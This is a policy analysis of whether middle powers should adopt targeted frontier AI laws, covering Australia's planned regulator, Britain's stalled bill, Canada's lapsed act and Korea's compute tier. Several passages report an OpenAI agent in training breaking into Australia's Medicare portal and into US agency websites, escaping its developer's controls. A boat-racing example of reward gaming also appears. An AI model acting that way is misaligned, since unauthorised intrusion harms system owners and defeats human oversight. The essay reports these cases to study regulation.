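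Trying to regulate foreign developers has drawbacks even if it fails. A middle power has limited influence over the United States, and a frontier law uses up some of it for the benefit of the whole world. Advocates of such laws can then seem indifferent to their own country's interests, and American advocates of AI safety have to deny that they are importing European regulation.

Leicht recommends that middle powers prepare for AI-enabled crime, develop defensive technology and plan for the economic disruption. In *The Race Worth Winning*, Leicht and Ball (2026) add that these countries can compete, and even lead, in adapting frontier AI to their governments and economies.

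### Information without control

One could reply that a country can ask for information, testing and incident notice without trying to control development. Leicht partly anticipates this. Some people say that domestic laws only set conditions for entering a market, but he argues that such a condition in effect regulates development if a company must change how it develops a model to enter a vital market.

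Leicht's answer holds only for duties that require the developer to change its work. A duty to tell the Australian government that an agent has broken into a Medicare website changes nothing about how the developer trains the agent. Handing over an existing safety framework unredacted changes very little. Testing before release is closer to what Leicht has in mind, because even a two-week delay can put a developer behind its competitors. Using a power to block a release worldwide would plainly be an attempt to control development.

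Leicht also doubts that the transparency the EU gained beyond SB 53 was worth the effort. A country that legislates now would need less effort because it can reuse existing drafting. It might also gain more, because no incident reports go abroad under SB 53. Its own hospitals and ministries would benefit, which weakens the objection that a frontier law sacrifices the national interest to a global cause.

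The European Commission's requests for information in August were only a mild test of his prediction about enforcement, because answering them costs a developer far less than a recall would. His prediction may well hold for expensive orders even if it fails for inexpensive ones.

Leicht expects public attention to make foreign rules harder to sustain, because governments become protective of their own companies, but it can also help a regulator. In a country that has just suffered an intrusion by a foreign company's agent, public attention can make a reporting duty easier to pass and embarrassing for the company to resist. Anthropic, for example, has said that governments should be able to block unsafe deployments through a fair statutory process. It would be awkward for a company with that position to oppose a duty merely to report incidents.

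Notice of incidents also supports the resilience that Leicht recommends. A health department that hears about a stolen password within 72 hours can change it, if it has the staff to do so. This is the best argument for combining a frontier law with his programme.

Others are more hopeful about how much middle powers can demand. An essay from Forethought, a research organisation, urges them to insist on the same commercial terms for frontier AI as American companies get. The Australian Institute of International Affairs' *The Framework Transfers, the Leverage Doesn't* is closer to Leicht's position on control. It argues that middle powers cannot enforce a pause in AI development, but can convene other countries and draft standards that rival great powers would not propose to each other.

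### Relying on disclosures made elsewhere

A government could also read what developers already publish for California and the EU instead of passing its own frontier law. The United States Studies Centre's *Landmark laws for AI transparency*, an Australian analysis, expects regulators and users overseas to benefit from disclosures under California's SB 53. These disclosures are free to read, so a foreign government would need only staff with the time and expertise to understand them.

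| Material | What anyone can read | What stays with officials or the company |
|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | The version published in California, possibly redacted | The full version, which signatories of the EU's Code send to the AI Office |
| Risk assessment for a new model | The developer's summary | Detailed results and methods |
| Risks from internal use | Nothing under this duty | Summaries sent to California's emergency office |
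| Critical safety incidents | Official summaries, from 2027 in California | The individual reports |
| Independent audit | A summary and redacted report, from 2028 in Illinois | The evidence the auditor examined |

A health ministry could use a published risk assessment to decide whether to buy a model. A national cybersecurity agency could compare companies' frameworks to see which promise weaker protection for model weights. It could also check, from outside, whether a company had tested a new model as its framework promised, and report any doubts to California's attorney general, though it would have no right to make the attorney general act.

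The missing material is what a government most needs in an emergency. An annual summary arrives too late to help a hospital whose systems an AI agent has broken into, and it may not name the hospital. Many intrusions don't meet California's definition of an incident, and even when one does, SB 53 doesn't require the developer to tell the affected country.

Officials in other countries can't rely on California or the EU to share everything developers file there, because confidentiality rules limit what those regulators can share and their first duty is to their own residents. But the developer already has the documents, so a short local law could require it to send a copy of whatever it files elsewhere, along with a separate notice of any incident that affects the country. The law should also specify what the documents must contain, in case California or the EU drops its requirement.

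This arrangement would suit a country with a small regulator. The country would still need a testing institute, either domestic or shared with neighbours, to check whether the developer's tests were any good and how the model performs in local languages and systems.

### American pressure and control over access

The United States can punish a country for its technology rules. In June 2025 President Trump broke off trade talks with Canada over its tax on digital services, and Canada dropped the tax two days later. In August he threatened tariffs and chip export restrictions against countries whose digital taxes or rules he considered discriminatory. In December the US Trade Representative named European companies, including SAP, Spotify and the AI developer Mistral, as possible targets of retaliation.

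None of these threats concerned a frontier AI law. Canada's tax would also have taken large sums directly from American companies, which a reporting duty would not. The threats still make Leicht's fear of retaliation reasonable, as do Trump's remarks on AI. In September 2026 he dismissed worldwide AI regulation as a "globalist scheme", according to *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*, a Bloomberg report published by Business Standard.

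The American government can also cut off foreign access to American models. On 12 June 2026 it ordered Anthropic to suspend access to two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for all foreign nationals, including those living in the United States and Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says the order gave no details of the security concern behind it. The company believed officials had learned of a way around Fable's safeguards, which it considered a minor flaw.

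The letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, which Bloomberg saw, required a licence for exporting the models to any destination or foreign person and threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to Business Standard's *Howard Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*. National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* calls this the first known American use of export controls against a specific frontier model.

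Anthropic disabled both models for every customer instead of separating users by nationality. This suggests that a company can't always divide access to a model at short notice, although blocking a whole country is easier than checking each user's citizenship. The Commerce Department lifted the controls within three weeks, and *Anthropic Restores Claude Mythos and Fable Access* (Zafar, 2026) reported on 1 July that access had returned.

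The interruption was short, but it showed foreign customers that they could lose a model overnight without explanation. A white paper described in the University of Surrey's *Frontier AI access is a growing national security question for the UK* (2026) treats such a loss of access as a threat to Britain's critical infrastructure, because network defenders increasingly need frontier AI.

Washington has also sought influence over who sees models before their release. Under a voluntary scheme the White House set up in June, the American government gets the first look at models above a classified threshold, according to RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier*. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026), citing a source familiar with the matter, reported that the White House asked OpenAI later that month to limit its GPT-5.6 model to partners the government had approved.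 A White House official later told CNBC that the government does not approve releases and that companies take part voluntarily. The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access* finds this hard to reconcile with the June directive, and a company might understandably treat a request from the government as an order.

In September, Anthropic did not give Britain's AISI its Mythos 5.1 model, saying that no organisation outside the United States had it. On 24 September, Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to hold back new models from AISI until American officials had reviewed them, and a British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg. The stated aim was to secure American systems first, according to CNA's *White House asks OpenAI, Anthropic to hold models from British testers*.

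The extent of the interruption is uncertain. According to Infosecurity Magazine, the Trump administration blocked every testing body outside the United States, but AISI had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release, and British ministers never confirmed a wider loss of access. The White House also asked for a delay, not a permanent refusal, although a delay can have the same result if the American review takes up all the time before release.

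On 12 October Narayan announced that AISI was testing the latest models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. He said keeping this access had taken weeks of work with the American government and the developers, according to The Tribune's *Build machines that serve us*. The announcement did not list every model, so it is unclear whether AISI had received Mythos 5.1. When asked how secure the access was, Narayan said a country relying on someone else's technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome", according to The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*.

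A British statute requiring tests before release would not have solved this problem by itself. A developer can't hand a model to foreign testers if an American export order forbids it, even if foreign law requires the tests. The foreign government could keep the model off its market until the tests were complete, but its own companies would then wait longer than their American competitors. An export order is less likely to block incident notices, because a developer can describe what its agent did to a hospital's computers without exporting the model. A foreign law should therefore put testing and incident notice in separate clauses, so that an American order blocking the tests does not give the developer an excuse to withhold the notice.

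## How close are Australia, the United Kingdom and Canada to a targeted law?

Australia is the closest of the three. Its government has announced a frontier law and plans to put a bill to parliament in 2027. Before it won the 2024 election, Britain's Labour Party promised binding rules for the makers of the most powerful models, but it has not introduced them. Canada has never proposed a law aimed only at frontier developers.

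Australia, the United Kingdom and Canada are all American allies that rely mainly on American models, and each has a government institute that works on the safety of advanced AI. The United Kingdom has slightly more at stake at home because Google DeepMind is based in London, though its parent company is American.

### Australia's first plan

In September 2024 Australia's industry minister, Ed Husic, published a proposals paper on mandatory guardrails for AI in high-risk settings. It listed ten duties for organisations that develop or deploy such systems, including risk management, testing, human oversight and record keeping. The paper also proposed applying the duties to general-purpose models, because nobody can foresee everything people will use them for.

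Husic's paper listed three ways to make the guardrails binding. Parliament could amend existing laws one at a time, pass a framework law to coordinate those amendments, or enact a single AI law for the whole economy. A Senate committee recommended the single law in the Parliament of Australia's *Final report* (2024), and also asked the government to name general-purpose models as a high-risk use. Under its proposal, frontier models would have been one category inside a comprehensive law, as they are in the EU.

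The government gave up this plan when it released its National AI Plan on 2 December 2025. Johnson's *Mandatory AI guardrails put 'on hold' with the release of national plan* (2025) says that Labor "dumped" the guardrails and gave business what it wanted, although the headline suggests a pause. The National AI Plan's safety chapter, the Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Keep Australians safe*, relies on existing laws and on reviews of particular areas, such as copyright, healthcare and medical device software.

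Ministers were still defending this approach in May 2026, when Andrew Charlton, the assistant minister for technology, said the government had not created a single AI regulator because AI would be embedded in "every single part of our economy", according to MLex's *Australians want safe AI they can trust, minister says* (2026). This is a good reason not to ask one body to supervise hospitals, banks and employers, but a much weaker reason not to have a regulator for a handful of companies that all do the same kind of work. The regulator announced in November was therefore a smaller change of policy than it might seem.

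By July, Charlton was separating the two problems himself. In a speech that month, he described a "second horizon" of AI safety, including autonomous systems, help with biological weapons, chatbots that influence millions of people at once, and misalignment, meaning systems that pursue goals their developers did not intend. His example of misalignment was a 2016 OpenAI experiment in which researchers rewarded a system for scoring points in a boat-racing game. It learned to collect points by hitting targets instead of finishing the race.

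The government left everyday harms to other laws. In July, the Attorney-General's Department promised to examine consumer law options for dealing with shops that use surveillance to set prices, and to develop a framework for automated decisions in federal agencies. By dividing AI policy this way, the government has already accepted the main premise of a targeted law.

### The July promise and the Medicare incident

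On 15 July 2026, Australian Prime Minister Anthony Albanese committed to legislation. Information Age, the Australian Computer Society's magazine, calls this a major pivot and says Labor would try to legislate national standards for AI companies and data centres. *AI in Australia's interests*, his press release accompanying the speech, added that no company should train AI on Australian creative works without the artist's control.

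Albanese did not yet know that an OpenAI agent had broken into a government website four weeks earlier. On 18 June the agent, which was still in training, entered a portal that publishes statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. iTnews reports that it reached public and non-public files, and that the incident also affected other federal and state data repositories. OpenAI told the government in September, and Albanese made the incident public on 23 September, according to Fladgate's *AI Round-Up* (2026).

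The incident therefore cannot explain why Australia decided to legislate, although news reports often present the new law as a response to it. The incident may explain the new regulator, as Boston 25 News' *Australia to launch AI safety regulator after OpenAI's breach*, an Associated Press report, suggests. In August, MLex's *Australian prime minister wants AI investment that maintains social license* (2026) described a single national framework under a central office in the prime minister's department, and its summary mentions no separate safety regulator. The government added one after September, and fast incident reporting became a central part of the plan.

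Albanese's earlier motive seems to have been to attract investment. In the August speech, he said Australia wanted investment in frontier AI and in large data centres for training it, but had to protect the industry's "social licence", meaning public acceptance. The Straits Times describes a growing local backlash over copyright and the energy that data centres use. OpenAI is involved in building a very large data centre outside Sydney. Rules for AI companies could make voters more willing to accept such projects, so in Albanese's account they help to attract investment.

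Australia also depends on foreign companies for the most advanced models. Its researchers and companies lost access to those models in June, when Washington imposed short-lived export controls, according to the Australian Academy of Science's *Submission* to a parliamentary inquiry. The Academy concluded that Australia should build its own computing capacity. A frontier law would not restore access in such a case, and there is little sign that the interruption influenced the July announcement.

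### What the rapid review recommended

The government ordered a rapid review of the incident, led by the prime minister's department. On 10 November the government published and accepted all 18 of the review's recommendations but withheld the full report. Albanese suggested this was for national security reasons.

One recommendation was to consider mandatory reporting, with deadlines, of misaligned behaviour and of cyber incidents caused by AI agents. Piper Alderman infers that the duty will probably extend beyond conventional data breaches. It would need to in order to cover cases like the agent's visit to the Medicare portal, which Albanese said had little direct effect. The useful thing to report in that case was that a prototype had escaped its developer's controls and was looking for ways into government systems.

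The review also recommended exploring protections for companies that report incidents, near misses and vulnerabilities. Australia already has "limited-use" rules, under which certain information a company gives cyber security agencies cannot be used as evidence against it in most enforcement action. The parliamentary committee on AI wants to extend this idea to frontier developers. According to Piper Alderman's summary of the committee's final report, regulators could not penalise a company using information it had to disclose, but they could still investigate independently and impose penalties based on what they found.

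Such a rule addresses a real problem. OpenAI took months to identify and report the intrusion, and a company that fears a large fine has a reason to investigate slowly or describe an event vaguely. But a company could also report early to protect itself from the consequences of poor security. A bill could reduce that risk by protecting only prompt and complete reports. The rule's value would depend largely on how easily the regulator could get the same facts another way, which could be difficult with an offshore developer.

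The review's ideas include criminal penalties for "egregious regulatory non-compliance" and, according to Information Age, a new "failure to prevent" offence. For the second, a prosecutor would have to show that a company was responsible for developing a model, that the model engaged in harmful conduct, and that the company had not taken reasonable steps to prevent the harm. The prosecutor would not have to prove that an employee intended the harm or knew of it. Tony Burke, the home affairs minister, said it should never be possible to argue "that someone didn't know the computer was loaded".

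Australia has used this approach before. Under a law in force since September 2024, a company can commit an offence if an associate bribes a foreign official for its benefit, unless it had adequate procedures to prevent the bribery. Companies and courts have long experience with anti-bribery procedures, but much less with judging what counts as a reasonable step to contain an AI agent. The proposed safety standards might help, since a court could consider whether the developer had followed them.

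It is unclear whether the June intrusion broke any existing law. The Australian Federal Police said in November that nobody had formally reported a crime and that it had not opened an investigation. Albanese did not answer directly when a journalist asked whether OpenAI had avoided charges because it had technically broken no law.

### The announcement of 10 November

The ministers published their plan for frontier companies on the same day as the recommendations. It contains six duties, which overlap with California's SB 53 but go further on several points.

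| Proposed Australian duty | Nearest equivalent in SB 53 | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| Maintain security controls at all stages of development and deployment | Large developers must explain how they protect unreleased model weights | Australia would require the controls themselves |
| Identify and manage serious risks | Large developers must assess catastrophic risks | "Serious" could cover harm far below California's threshold |
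| Allow independent evaluation of models | None, though large developers must disclose the part any outside evaluators played | A new duty |
| Notify the government of incidents rapidly | Report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or 24 hours if there is imminent danger to life | Australia has not set a deadline or a definition |
| Maintain and publish safety and security frameworks | Large developers must write, publish and follow a framework | Little, on the wording so far |
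| Respond to updated standards and rules | None; only the legislature can change the duties | Officials might be able to change the rules without a new act |

SB 53 also protects whistleblowers, but the Australian duties include nothing similar. CSIS found whistleblower protections in most of the frontier frameworks it compared, so a bill without them would be unusual. The omission may matter less in a country where frontier developers have few safety staff, but an employee in San Francisco might still want to warn the Australian regulator about something that happened in Australia.

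Charlton had explained the reasoning behind the plan in a speech in Sydney on 8 October. According to a Russian-language report, *Австралия пойдёт по пути техники безопасности* (2026), he argued that voluntary codes are often too weak when companies face competitive pressure, while detailed rules go out of date with each generation of models. He proposed that the state set a standard for companies' safety processes and leave companies responsible for finding, testing and managing the risks. He compared this with the regulation of workplace safety, critical infrastructure, banks and parts of aviation.

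If the bill follows this approach, the Australian regulator could find a company's process inadequate even if the company followed it exactly, which California's officials cannot do. But unlike workplace inspectors and bank supervisors, it would begin without the ability to visit the businesses it regulates or a regime built on decades of experience of what a sound process looks like.

The announcement left the most important legal details open. It describes frontier AI only as "the most sophisticated models at the cutting edge of current technological capability". Piper Alderman's questions for the drafters include whether the test will depend on training compute, capability, revenue or something else, what counts as a serious risk, what "rapidly" means, and whether penalties will apply to individual directors. The ministers promised "significant penalties" but gave no figure.

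The protections in their statement would apply to all frontier companies "that wish to operate in Australia". That wording may matter a good deal because it attaches the duties to the company as a whole, so they could cover unreleased prototypes like the one that entered the Medicare portal.

### Who would do the testing

Information Age reports that the Australian AI Safety Institute, part of the industry department, would carry out the independent assessments. The new regulator would enforce the law, drawing on the institute's technical expertise. The institute is still young, but the Attorney-General's Department says it has begun testing frontier systems and has set up research partnerships, including one on alignment with CSIRO, the national science agency. The Australian Computer Society asked where the people able to test these models and investigate incidents were in the plan, and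 how anyone would know they were capable.

The parliamentary committee set out its ideas in a letter to Albanese on 12 October and in a final report with 46 recommendations, which Piper Alderman summarised on 2 December. The committee recommends more money for the institute and a standing parliamentary committee on AI. It also wants evaluators inside the laboratories, and because frontier developers train their models abroad, it suggests that they could meet this demand through the international network of AI safety institutes.

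Using evaluations by foreign partner institutes would let Australia rely on testers who are already close to the companies. But it would also make an Australian legal duty depend on institutes that may have no right to share what they find and, like Britain's AISI, can lose access to new models. An Australian bill would need to specify what happens if no partner institute can do the evaluation.

### A plan without a bill

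White's *Australia rolls out new AI regulator, frontier model security obligations* describes only plans, although its headline gives the impression that the regulator already exists and a caption calls it "newly formed". Piper Alderman noted in December that any reforms still had to go through the usual legislative and regulatory processes.

The timetable also seems to have slipped. In October, UA.News' *Australian committee recommends oversight of AI companies*, citing the broadcaster ABC, said the government aimed to introduce the legislation by the end of 2026 and pass it early in 2027. A month later, Information Age reported that the government would give further details by the end of 2026 and introduce the legislation in 2027. The ministers have said they will consult before finalising the details.

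The bill's political prospects are fairly good. Labor has a majority in the House of Representatives but needs votes from other parties in the Senate. The committee's Labor chair, Jo Briskey, and its Liberal deputy chair, Jonno Duniam, both signed its October letter. Piper Alderman found that each of the government's six duties reflects a recommendation in that letter. Duniam's signature does not commit his party to a particular bill, but it suggests that support for the principle is not especially partisan.

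Copyright is more likely to cause trouble. The Standards for AI also cover data centres and perhaps other areas. The committee was divided over whether AI companies should need permission to train on creative work, and Senator David Pocock's dissenting report argued for requiring permission and leaving copyright law unchanged for three years. If the government puts frontier safety and copyright into one bill, a copyright dispute could delay the rules on rogue agents. Separate bills would avoid that problem, but the government would lose a chance to trade concessions between them.

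### Did Australia copy California or the EU?

In statements quoted in news reports, Australian ministers present the plan as home-grown and cite neither California nor the EU as their model. Albanese called Australia "the first mover in this space", which is hard to accept because the EU's duties for frontier models have applied since August 2025 and California's since January 2026. He took a similar line in his July speech, *AI in Australia's interests* (Albanese, 2026), contrasting the economic policies of Thatcher's Britain and Reagan's America with Australia's different choice in the 1980s.

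Australia had foreign examples to draw on. Husic's 2024 paper looked to the EU and Canada for precedents, and the United States Studies Centre in Sydney reported that Newsom had invited other jurisdictions to use SB 53 as a blueprint. The committee recommends alignment with international standards "where appropriate", and the ministers expect the institute to advise "as global standards evolve".

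Australian officials may have drawn on foreign sources even though politicians haven't mentioned any, since politicians have reasons not to. But the overlap between the texts doesn't prove copying. CSIS found that nearly all the frameworks it examined require security measures in addition to the four duties they share, and an official drafting a frontier law from scratch would probably arrive at something similar. The Australian plan looks most like a national response that draws on ideas already circulating among governments and companies.

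The bill will be better evidence of which laws influenced it. A threshold of 10^26 operations, a revenue limit equivalent to US$500 million or a definition of catastrophe that starts at 50 casualties would clearly suggest California's influence. A category of systemic risk or a code of practice drafted with the industry would suggest the EU's. If the drafters build on Charlton's comparison with workplace safety, their closest model may be an Australian workplace safety statute.

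### Britain's promise of binding rules

In its manifesto for the July 2024 election, Labour promised binding regulation for "the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models". This was a proposal for a targeted frontier law, made more than a year before California enacted SB 53. After the election, the King's Speech, which sets out a government's legislative plans, said ministers would seek to establish appropriate legislation for such developers, but it did not list a bill. In November 2024 the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, said he expected to legislate within about a year to make companies' voluntary testing commitments binding and the AI Safety Institute independent of ministers.

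The first reported reason for the delay was the change of government in Washington. The Guardian reported in February 2025 that ministers had postponed the bill to align with the Trump administration, and that they feared regulation would make Britain less attractive to AI companies. The same month, Britain declined to sign the Paris AI summit declaration and renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute (AISI).

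In June 2025 the Guardian reported that Kyle now wanted a comprehensive bill covering copyright as well as safety, and that it would not appear for at least another year. The House of Lords had repeatedly tried to use a separate data bill to make AI companies disclose which copyrighted works they trained on, and ministers had promised to return to the subject. Unlike a short bill on testing, a comprehensive bill could not pass without settling that dispute.

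Meanwhile, the government relied on sector regulators. Baroness Lloyd of Effra, a minister quoted in Ritchie's *Burnham should regulate AI at the model level*, defended this "context-based approach", in which regulators who know their sectors supervise AI "at the point of use". Ritchie accepts that this works for some problems but also wants mandatory testing before models are released. He says the government wouldn't need to devise the rules from scratch, because most frontier companies had agreed to suitable principles at the 2024 Seoul summit.

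Testimony to Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights gives some support to both positions. In Computer Weekly's *Transnational AI regulation needed to protect human rights in the UK*, several regulators say their greatest difficulty is a lack of resources, not legal powers. A frontier law would not help them much. But Meta's deputy chief privacy officer, Rob Sherman, told the same committee in February 2026 that his company doesn't build separate models for different countries. A regulator that deals with one hospital or employer at a time cannot influence how Meta builds the model they all use, so somebody has to deal with the developer directly.

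Andy Burnham's government, which took over in 2026, has been slightly more open to legislation. The law firm TLT (2026) reports that the government abolished the technology department but strengthened Narayan's role as AI minister. Narayan told Reuters that the government would consider formal regulation of advanced models if voluntary safeguards stopped working.

A month later, AISI did not receive Anthropic's Mythos 5.1 model before its release. Mondaq's *AI Regulation Under Pressure* says this was the first time this had happened with a major model and that it exposed the limits of the voluntary system. The episode nearly met the condition Narayan had set, although a British statute could not have removed the White House's objections to early foreign testing.

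In October 2026 Narayan opposed introducing an AI bill for its own sake, but left open the possibility of changing the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill instead. The government introduced that bill in November 2025. It updates the security rules for essential services such as energy, transport and health, and extends them to data centres and to companies that manage other organisations' computer systems. As introduced, it requires regulated companies to give a first notice of a significant incident within 24 hours and a full report within 72 hours. The maximum fine is £17 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

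An amendment could require frontier developers to report intrusions by their agents under the same system. It would give Britain faster notice than New York's 72 hours and much larger fines than California's, and ministers wouldn't have to find time for a new bill. But it would borrow one element of a targeted frontier law rather than create one. Cyber security law deals with things like stolen passwords and breached servers, so it would be an awkward place to regulate a model that helps somebody make a pathogen. The amendment would probably also leave AISI's testing voluntary.

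The main critics want much more. In September the human rights committee called the existing legal framework "patchy and confused" and recommended a new law covering the whole life of an AI system and its supply chain. It also wants an independent oversight body, stronger safeguards for automated decisions and a statutory basis for AISI. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, has argued since 2024 that AISI's evaluations cannot protect the public unless regulators can compel access to models and keep unsafe ones off the market. In a survey it published with the Alan Turing Institute in 2025, 72% of respondents said laws would make them more comfortable with AI.

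OpenAI has also called for AI-specific British rules with a central role for AISI, according to Mondaq. But supporters of legislation do not all want the same law. The companies and many safety campaigners are mainly concerned with frontier models, while the human rights committee is also concerned about hiring, policing and public services. Mondaq expects that an eventual bill may be broader than the companies want. If ministers try again to satisfy everyone in one bill, they could repeat the delays of 2025.

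### Canada's lapsed bill and its successors

Canada was the first of the three to try a comprehensive law. In June 2022 Justin Trudeau's government introduced the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act as part of Bill C-27, which would also have rewritten the country's privacy law. The act would have required organisations responsible for "high-impact" AI systems to assess and reduce the risks, keep records and notify a minister if a system caused material harm. Companies could have been fined up to 5% of worldwide revenue for the worst offences.

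The bill left the meaning of "high-impact" to later regulations, and critics said Parliament could not judge a law whose scope it did not know. They also objected that the industry department would both promote AI and police it. In late 2023 the government proposed amendments that named categories of high-impact use, such as hiring and healthcare, and added duties for general-purpose systems. The bill lapsed when Trudeau prorogued Parliament on 6 January 2025, before the House of Commons committee had finished its work on it.

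Mark Carney's government did not revive Canada's earlier AI bill. Evan Solomon, whom Carney appointed as the country's first AI minister in May 2025, said the following month that Canada would put less emphasis on warnings and regulation and concentrate on the economic benefits of AI. In 2026 the government turned to narrower bills on chatbots and privacy. Neither kind of law singles out the companies that train the largest models, because a chatbot law applies to a service whatever model runs it, and a privacy law depends on what a company does with personal data.

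A mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, in February 2026 gave Canada its own reason to think about chatbots first. The public learned afterwards that OpenAI had banned the attacker's ChatGPT account months before the attack because of violent content but had not alerted the police. A frontier law like California's would have been of little use, because the failure was in how a company dealt with a dangerous customer. No model had escaped control, and a user's conversations are not a critical safety incident under such a law.

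For frontier models, Canada prefers to work with other governments on testing. It founded an AI safety institute in November 2024, with C$50 million over five years, and belongs to the international network of such institutes. In September 2026, European Commission President Ursula von der Leyen named Canada and Britain as partners for work on model evaluation. Carney has also proposed an international technology stability board. Shared testing suits a country that cannot easily examine every model alone, but without a law, Canada depends on developers or foreign institutes for the results.

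Canada also signed a joint statement that month with Australia, Finland, Norway, Singapore and the European Commission. Information Age's *Albanese backs global push for tighter AI safeguards* reports that the leaders warned that work to contain the risks was not keeping pace with AI development and that industry and governments "must act now". Australia was already preparing legislation when it signed, while Canada was not preparing a frontier law, so governments that agree about the danger evidently do not always respond the same way at home.

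A targeted law would burden Canadian companies very little. Epoch AI's 2025 list of models trained with more than 10^25 operations included none from a Canadian developer, not even Cohere, the country's best-known AI company. The fear of burdening a national champion is therefore a better argument against reviving the comprehensive bill than against adopting a frontier law.

### Why Australia has gone further

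The Medicare incident gave Australian ministers a concrete failure that a frontier law could address. In Britain, the problem in September was that the country's testers had not received a particular model. In Canada, earlier in the year, a chatbot company had not called the police. In each country, ministers are considering or have proposed a measure that addresses a problem close to the one the public had just heard about. Three cases are too few to establish a rule, but they suggest that the kind of incident, as well as its severity, affects how ministers respond.

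An incident alone isn't enough to produce a frontier law. OpenAI also disclosed that its agents had gained unauthorised access to American federal agencies' websites, and Congress has not passed such a law in response. Australia had decided to legislate before it learned of the Medicare portal incident, so its ministers could add reporting duties to an existing plan. A British minister who wanted to react as quickly would have to start with a cyber security bill written for another purpose.

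Relations with Washington constrain all three governments, but they have different things to lose. Britain has the most valuable access of the three to unreleased American models, and that access depends on agreements. Canada sells most of its exports to the United States and has already dropped its digital services tax under American pressure. Australia depends on the United States for its defence, yet it has gone ahead with rules that American technology companies dislike, including its ban on social media accounts for children under 16. It might not do the same with a frontier law if the United States responded with tariffs.

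Existing institutions can make a law seem less urgent. British ministers can point to AISI's record of early access as evidence that the voluntary approach works most of the time. Australia's institute has no comparable record, so a statutory right to evaluate models would give it access that it could not easily obtain by reputation. Australia has some experience of enforcing rules against foreign platforms through its eSafety Commissioner, an online safety regulator created in 2015, and Britain has similar experience through its communications regulator, Ofcom. Canada's attempt to create an online harms regulator lapsed in January 2025 along with the AI bill.

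All three governments want AI investment. British and Canadian ministers have tended to treat new rules as a possible deterrent to it, while Albanese presents them as a condition of public support for data centres. His government also hopes companies will train frontier models in Australia, because it believes this would give officials more "access and influence".

The committee's recommendations could work against that hope. It wants the Australian Signals Directorate, the country's electronic intelligence agency, to get early access to new models as a condition of training them in Australia. A developer that trains in Texas and only sells to Australians would avoid this condition. A company may therefore prefer to train elsewhere, unless the bill puts similar duties on both kinds of developer or the government offers cheap power or quick planning approval in return.

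## Why do other countries prefer a broad law or no binding law?

The August 2026 survey by Schwab and colleagues covers twenty jurisdictions, ranging from the EU, Britain and Japan to Kenya, Peru and South Africa. None of them hosts a frontier developer. Nearly all have written something about general-purpose AI, but few have put binding duties on the companies that build the models.

### What the survey found

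Between 8 June and 30 July 2026, five researchers read statutes, regulations, official guidance, national strategies and bills, and kept 101 documents that either define a class of general-purpose AI or respond to a risk specific to it. They sorted the relevant clauses into four areas: assessing systemic risk, evaluating models, prohibiting certain uses or abilities (and detecting breaches), and reporting serious incidents. If a completed search found nothing in an area, they recorded the absence as a result. Outside experts checked the findings for each jurisdiction.

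The researchers found 382 provisions, of which 85 (22%) are in binding law. The EU has 26 of those and Brazil has 18, together more than half. Ten of the twenty jurisdictions have no binding provision of their own.

The paper puts the number of jurisdictions with provisions in at least three of the four areas at sixteen in its summary and fifteen in its conclusion. Germany may explain the difference, because it has provisions in three areas only if you count directly applicable EU law.

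A similar problem affects the claim that no jurisdiction outside the EU imposes a binding evaluation duty on model developers. The paper's chapter on evaluation counts Article 30 of South Korea's AI law as such a duty. That article mainly provides state support for voluntary testing and certification, and requires companies to make an effort to have certain systems certified in advance. Such a rule would be hard to break, so the claim is roughly right in substance.

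Most of the other provisions apply to someone other than the developer or leave the developer to assess itself. Public authorities hold 46% of the duties to assess systemic risk. Of the 136 provisions on evaluation, 90 include self-assessment. Of the 127 prohibitions, 90 ban a use of AI and only 24 ban a capability. Only 27 provisions cover the reporting of serious incidents, and three of those set both a deadline and a consequence for missing it. Outside the EU, no model provider has a binding duty to report a serious AI incident.

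Governments have mostly given AI work to existing institutions. About four in five of the 144 public bodies in the survey existed before they took on this work. A financial supervisor can write to its banks about AI without waiting for parliament, but it has no authority over an AI lab in San Francisco. In practice, these countries have already done much of what Leicht recommends by concentrating on how people use AI.

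The survey has several limits, most of which its authors acknowledge:

- The researchers chose the twenty jurisdictions deliberately, so the percentages do not describe the rest of the world.
- They made one record per section of a document, so a high count may only mean that a text is long.
- They built their categories partly from the EU's AI Act, which helps the EU to come out as the most complete.
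- They left out defence and national security, where some of the strictest rules may be.
- They stopped at the end of July, before Australia announced its frontier regulator.

They also recorded what the texts require rather than what happens in practice. A Japanese expert told them that companies take a ministry's guidance to mean "obey". In the United Arab Emirates, a bank that ignores the central bank's guidance on AI risks losing its licence. Some of the 78% of provisions that are not binding may therefore have more effect than their legal form suggests.

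A count of provisions can't show why a country lacks a frontier law, because a government that studied and rejected such a law looks the same in the data as one that never discussed the idea. Finding the reason requires looking at particular countries.

### South Korea's frontier tier

South Korea has a comprehensive law that includes a frontier tier. The AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026, and most of its provisions promote the industry. The Korea Herald's *Korea sets AI safety rules, first in world* lists three areas that the Act regulates: "high-performance" AI, the labelling of AI-generated content, and "high-impact" uses in fields such as energy, transport and finance.

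According to ZDNet Korea's *정부, AI기본법 시행 임박…"AI 산업 진흥·신뢰 우선"*, a model falls in the high-performance tier only if its training used at least 10^26 operations, it uses the most advanced technology, and it is likely to have a broad and serious effect on fundamental rights. Cooley's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* (2026), a law firm's summary, lists the resulting duties as a risk management plan, measures to protect users throughout the system's life, and reporting. In the EU, it is up to the developer to rebut the presumption based on compute, whereas a Korean official would have to establish all three conditions.

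When the act took effect, the government said that no model in Korea or abroad qualified. Ryu Je-myung, the vice minister responsible, described the tier as preparation for superintelligent AI and said that no such AI with around 10^26 operations existed yet, according to ZDNet Korea's *글로벌진출 위해 AI신뢰 갖춰야...정부, 기업 지원하겠다*. But Epoch AI estimates that Grok-3 had passed 10^26 operations almost a year earlier. The government can be right only if the other two conditions exclude such models, and neither condition includes a numerical threshold.

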